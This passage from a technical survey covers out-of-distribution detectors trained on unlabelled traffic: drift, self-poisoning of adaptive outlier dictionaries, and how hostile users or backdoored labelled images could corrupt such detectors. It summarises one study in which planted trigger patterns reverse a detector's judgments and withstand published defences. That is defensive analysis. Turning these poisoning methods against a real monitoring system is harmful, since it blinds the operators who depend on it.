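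The choice of which images to label would also matter more if unknown classes were rarer. At a share of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 images contains one image from an unknown class on average. But if people label only the images with the highest scores, they never see the confidently classified outliers that SAL also misses. Choosing some of the images at random would give the operator a chance of finding these outliers.

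On PACS, human feedback raised both average accuracy and accuracy on sketches to 91.3%. The gain is much larger than SCONE's, but the comparison favours human feedback if people labelled images in the new style, as the method implies, because the competing methods had no such labels.

AHA collects human labels in the region that best separates shifted known classes from unknown ones. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AHA outperforms SCONE. *ASAT* (2025) uses human feedback to adapt both the detection score and the threshold.

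### Outliers and known classes that change over time

A round of labelling covers only the inputs from one period. New kinds of outlier can appear later, and a detector may miss most of them, as WOODS did in the non-stationary tests on house numbers.

Retraining on recent traffic only helps after some new outliers have already got through. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, a new kind of outlier makes up 0.5% of them, and the detector misses 70% of these outliers. With retraining every 30 days, about 1,050 could get through before the next update. Weekly retraining would reduce this to 245. However, a week of traffic would contain only 350 of the new outliers among 70,000 inputs, and this 0.5% is a tenth of the lowest proportion at which Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested WOODS.

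*Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (2026) points out that outlier training is meant for a fixed environment, and instead analyses how a whole sequence of updates affects detection in the long run.

Naiknaware and colleagues let all three parts of the mixture change from one period to the next. They found that SCONE performs worse when it moves to new domains. Their extension, Temp-SCONE, adds a penalty when the classifier's confidence shifts too much between periods, so that each update disturbs the previous solution less.

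Temp-SCONE was tested on CLEAR, which contains photographs from ten successive periods, and on a century of American yearbook portraits divided into seven periods. It was generally more accurate than SCONE on noisy images from both. Its effect on outlier detection was mixed with a convolutional network but clearer with a vision transformer, where its FPR95 was lower than SCONE's in the later periods of CLEAR.

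The penalty did not help when the data changed abruptly. Naiknaware and colleagues trained the networks on CIFAR-10, Imagenette, CINIC-10 and STL-10 in turn, and the miss rate rose sharply after the first dataset with or without the penalty. This is a severe test because the known classes changed along with the style of the photographs. Imagenette's classes, for example, include golf balls and parachutes, which are not in CIFAR-10.

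Temp-SCONE also needs more information than a log of unlabelled inputs contains. Its training procedure loads labelled ID data for every period and keeps the shifted images in a separate set. An operator would therefore have to keep labelling new examples and identify which wild images are shifted.

Some detectors update themselves during use without retraining the network. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a dictionary of features from probable outliers and adds to it as test images arrive. The dictionary starts empty, so the method initially uses artificial outliers made from ID images. The paper reports a 26.0% improvement in FPR95 over the previous best method, with CIFAR-100 as ID and distant OOD sets.

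*Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) uses a model that compares images with words. The method selects test images whose detection scores fall in a chosen range, finds the words that best match them, and adds these words to its description of what is OOD. Both methods can respond to a new outlier much sooner than monthly retraining can, but they rely on the detector itself to identify which inputs are outliers.

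### Learning from the detector's own decisions

A dictionary of probable outliers fills with familiar inputs when there are no outliers to add. Suppose the detector adds the five most suspicious inputs from every batch. If outliers arrive in bursts, many batches contain only familiar inputs, and the detector adds the five most unusual of those. Similar inputs then look more suspicious in the next batch, which leads to more false alarms and more wrong additions. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls this self-poisoning and finds that it sets in abruptly, as a phase transition, when outliers are rare and arrive in clusters, as they usually do in production monitoring.

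An operator can set a fixed detector's threshold for a chosen false alarm rate using ID data alone, but the rate will hold only if later familiar inputs follow the same distribution. Across the settings in the self-poisoning study, detectors calibrated on training data had a false alarm rate 1.94 times the intended one, so a 5% limit would become 9.7%. This happened because the spread of the familiar inputs' features changed, so correcting for a change in their average did not help.

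The study also proves that unlabelled inputs cannot always show what has changed. It constructs two cases that produce the same stream of unlabelled data. In the first, the familiar inputs drift harmlessly, and the detector should accept the new inputs. In the second, outliers arrive that look exactly like the rarest familiar inputs, and the detector should flag them. The three-part mixture has the same ambiguity, since either cars in snow or deer can explain an excess of unusual images.

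Self-poisoning of an outlier dictionary makes the detector reject too much. Updating the familiar sample can have the opposite effect. Suppose an operator wants to keep up with drift and replaces the labelled ID sample with recent inputs that the detector accepted. Their distribution is

$$P_{\text{acc}}(x) = \frac{P_{\text{wild}}(x)}{R_{\text{wild}}} \ \text{ if the detector accepted } x, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

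so the ratio $P_{\text{wild}}(x)/P_{\text{acc}}(x)$ equals $R_{\text{wild}}$ for every accepted input, familiar or not. A new detector trained on this comparison can learn nothing except the old detector's decisions. Any kind of outlier that the old one missed now counts as familiar.

For example, suppose 10% of traffic is OOD and the detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. It then accepts 87.5% of the traffic, and 2.3% of what it accepts is OOD. Even this small amount of contamination removes all evidence that the missed outliers are OOD.

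Keeping some of the original labelled data in the new ID sample preserves part of the evidence. If half of the sample comes from the original data and half from accepted traffic, the ratio is 1.75 for a missed outlier unlike any familiar input and about 0.89 for a typical familiar input. WOODS and SAL avoid the problem entirely by always comparing traffic with the original labelled data, but drift makes these data less and less like current familiar inputs.

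Fresh labels can resolve this dilemma. In the example, 500 randomly chosen accepted inputs would contain about 11 missed outliers on average. A person checking the inputs could remove the outliers and confirm that the rest still belong to known classes. The checked inputs could then be used to update the ID sample without copying the detector's mistakes.

### Inputs submitted to mislead training

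Drift and self-poisoning are unintentional, but a hostile user can also corrupt the training data deliberately. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) observes that when a system learns from its users' inputs, an attacker only needs an account to contribute training data.

The mixture equation shows what such a user can achieve against a WOODS-like detector. If hostile inputs make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the traffic and come from a distribution $Q$, the ratio that the detector learns becomes

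$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{P_{\text{wild}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} + \varepsilon\,\frac{Q(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The second term is never negative, so hostile inputs can make similar inputs look more suspicious but cannot directly make an outlier look familiar, provided that the attacker cannot alter the labelled data. This protection disappears if accepted traffic is added to the ID sample.

The attacker could still cause false alarms. Suppose a class makes up 10% of ordinary familiar inputs, and the attacker submits typical examples of it that make up 5% of all traffic. If a tenth of the original traffic is OOD, the ratio for this class rises to about 1.36, while other clearly familiar inputs stay at 0.86. The detector would then tend to flag the class first. A false alarm limit of 5% would let it reject up to half of the class, leaving fewer false alarms for catching outliers that partly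 resemble familiar inputs.

The usual defence against poisoned data is to remove outliers before training. A method that learns from wild data cannot do this safely, because it needs the outliers. The 2017 work on certified defences also found that filters that learn from the possibly poisoned data can be much weaker than filters trained on independent data. SAL's filter is of the weaker kind, since its main gradient direction comes from the wild data. Many similar submissions could turn that direction away from a rarer kind of outlier.

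These possibilities are theoretical, and there appear to be no published experiments that poison a detector trained on wild data. The nearest evidence concerns labelled data. In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) studied an attacker who can alter up to a tenth of a classifier's labelled training images. The attacker hides faint patterns in these images so that the same patterns later make outliers look familiar or familiar inputs look like outliers.

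On Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, the detector had an AUROC of 84.1% on normal images and 2.3% on images carrying the hidden patterns, so it ranked almost every pair of manipulated images in the wrong order. Under nine older attacks, which aim to make classifiers confuse known classes, the AUROC was between 44.2% and 60.1%. The operator would not have discovered either kind of attack by testing the detector on normal images.

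Taghavi and Mirzaei then applied seven published defences. Some remove suspicious parts of the network, and others retrain it to ignore hidden patterns. The AUROC on manipulated street scenes rose only to between 9.2% and 15.8%. On photographs of public figures, it rose from 2.7% to between 6.0% and 14.5%.

The attack requires false labels, and a user who only submits unlabelled inputs cannot provide them. It becomes relevant when an operator trains on accepted inputs using their predicted labels, or lets outsiders do the labelling.

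### Evidence from real operating data

The studies of SCONE and human feedback, like the WOODS and SAL experiments, used artificial mixtures of benchmark datasets. None reports training a detector on the logged inputs of a working system, so their miss rates are weak evidence of the miss rates to expect in a clinic or on a road.

Benchmarks built from field data come somewhat closer. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses images from wildlife cameras, where new species are the semantic shift and new camera locations are the covariate shift. Its second part uses images of buildings and land, where unfamiliar categories are the semantic shift and a change of year is the covariate shift.

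The benchmark includes known classes under both the training conditions and new ones, so researchers can measure separately how many unknown species a detector misses and how often it rejects a familiar animal because the camera has moved. FPR95 on a CIFAR benchmark does not measure the second kind of error, which may matter more for a detector trained on wild data.
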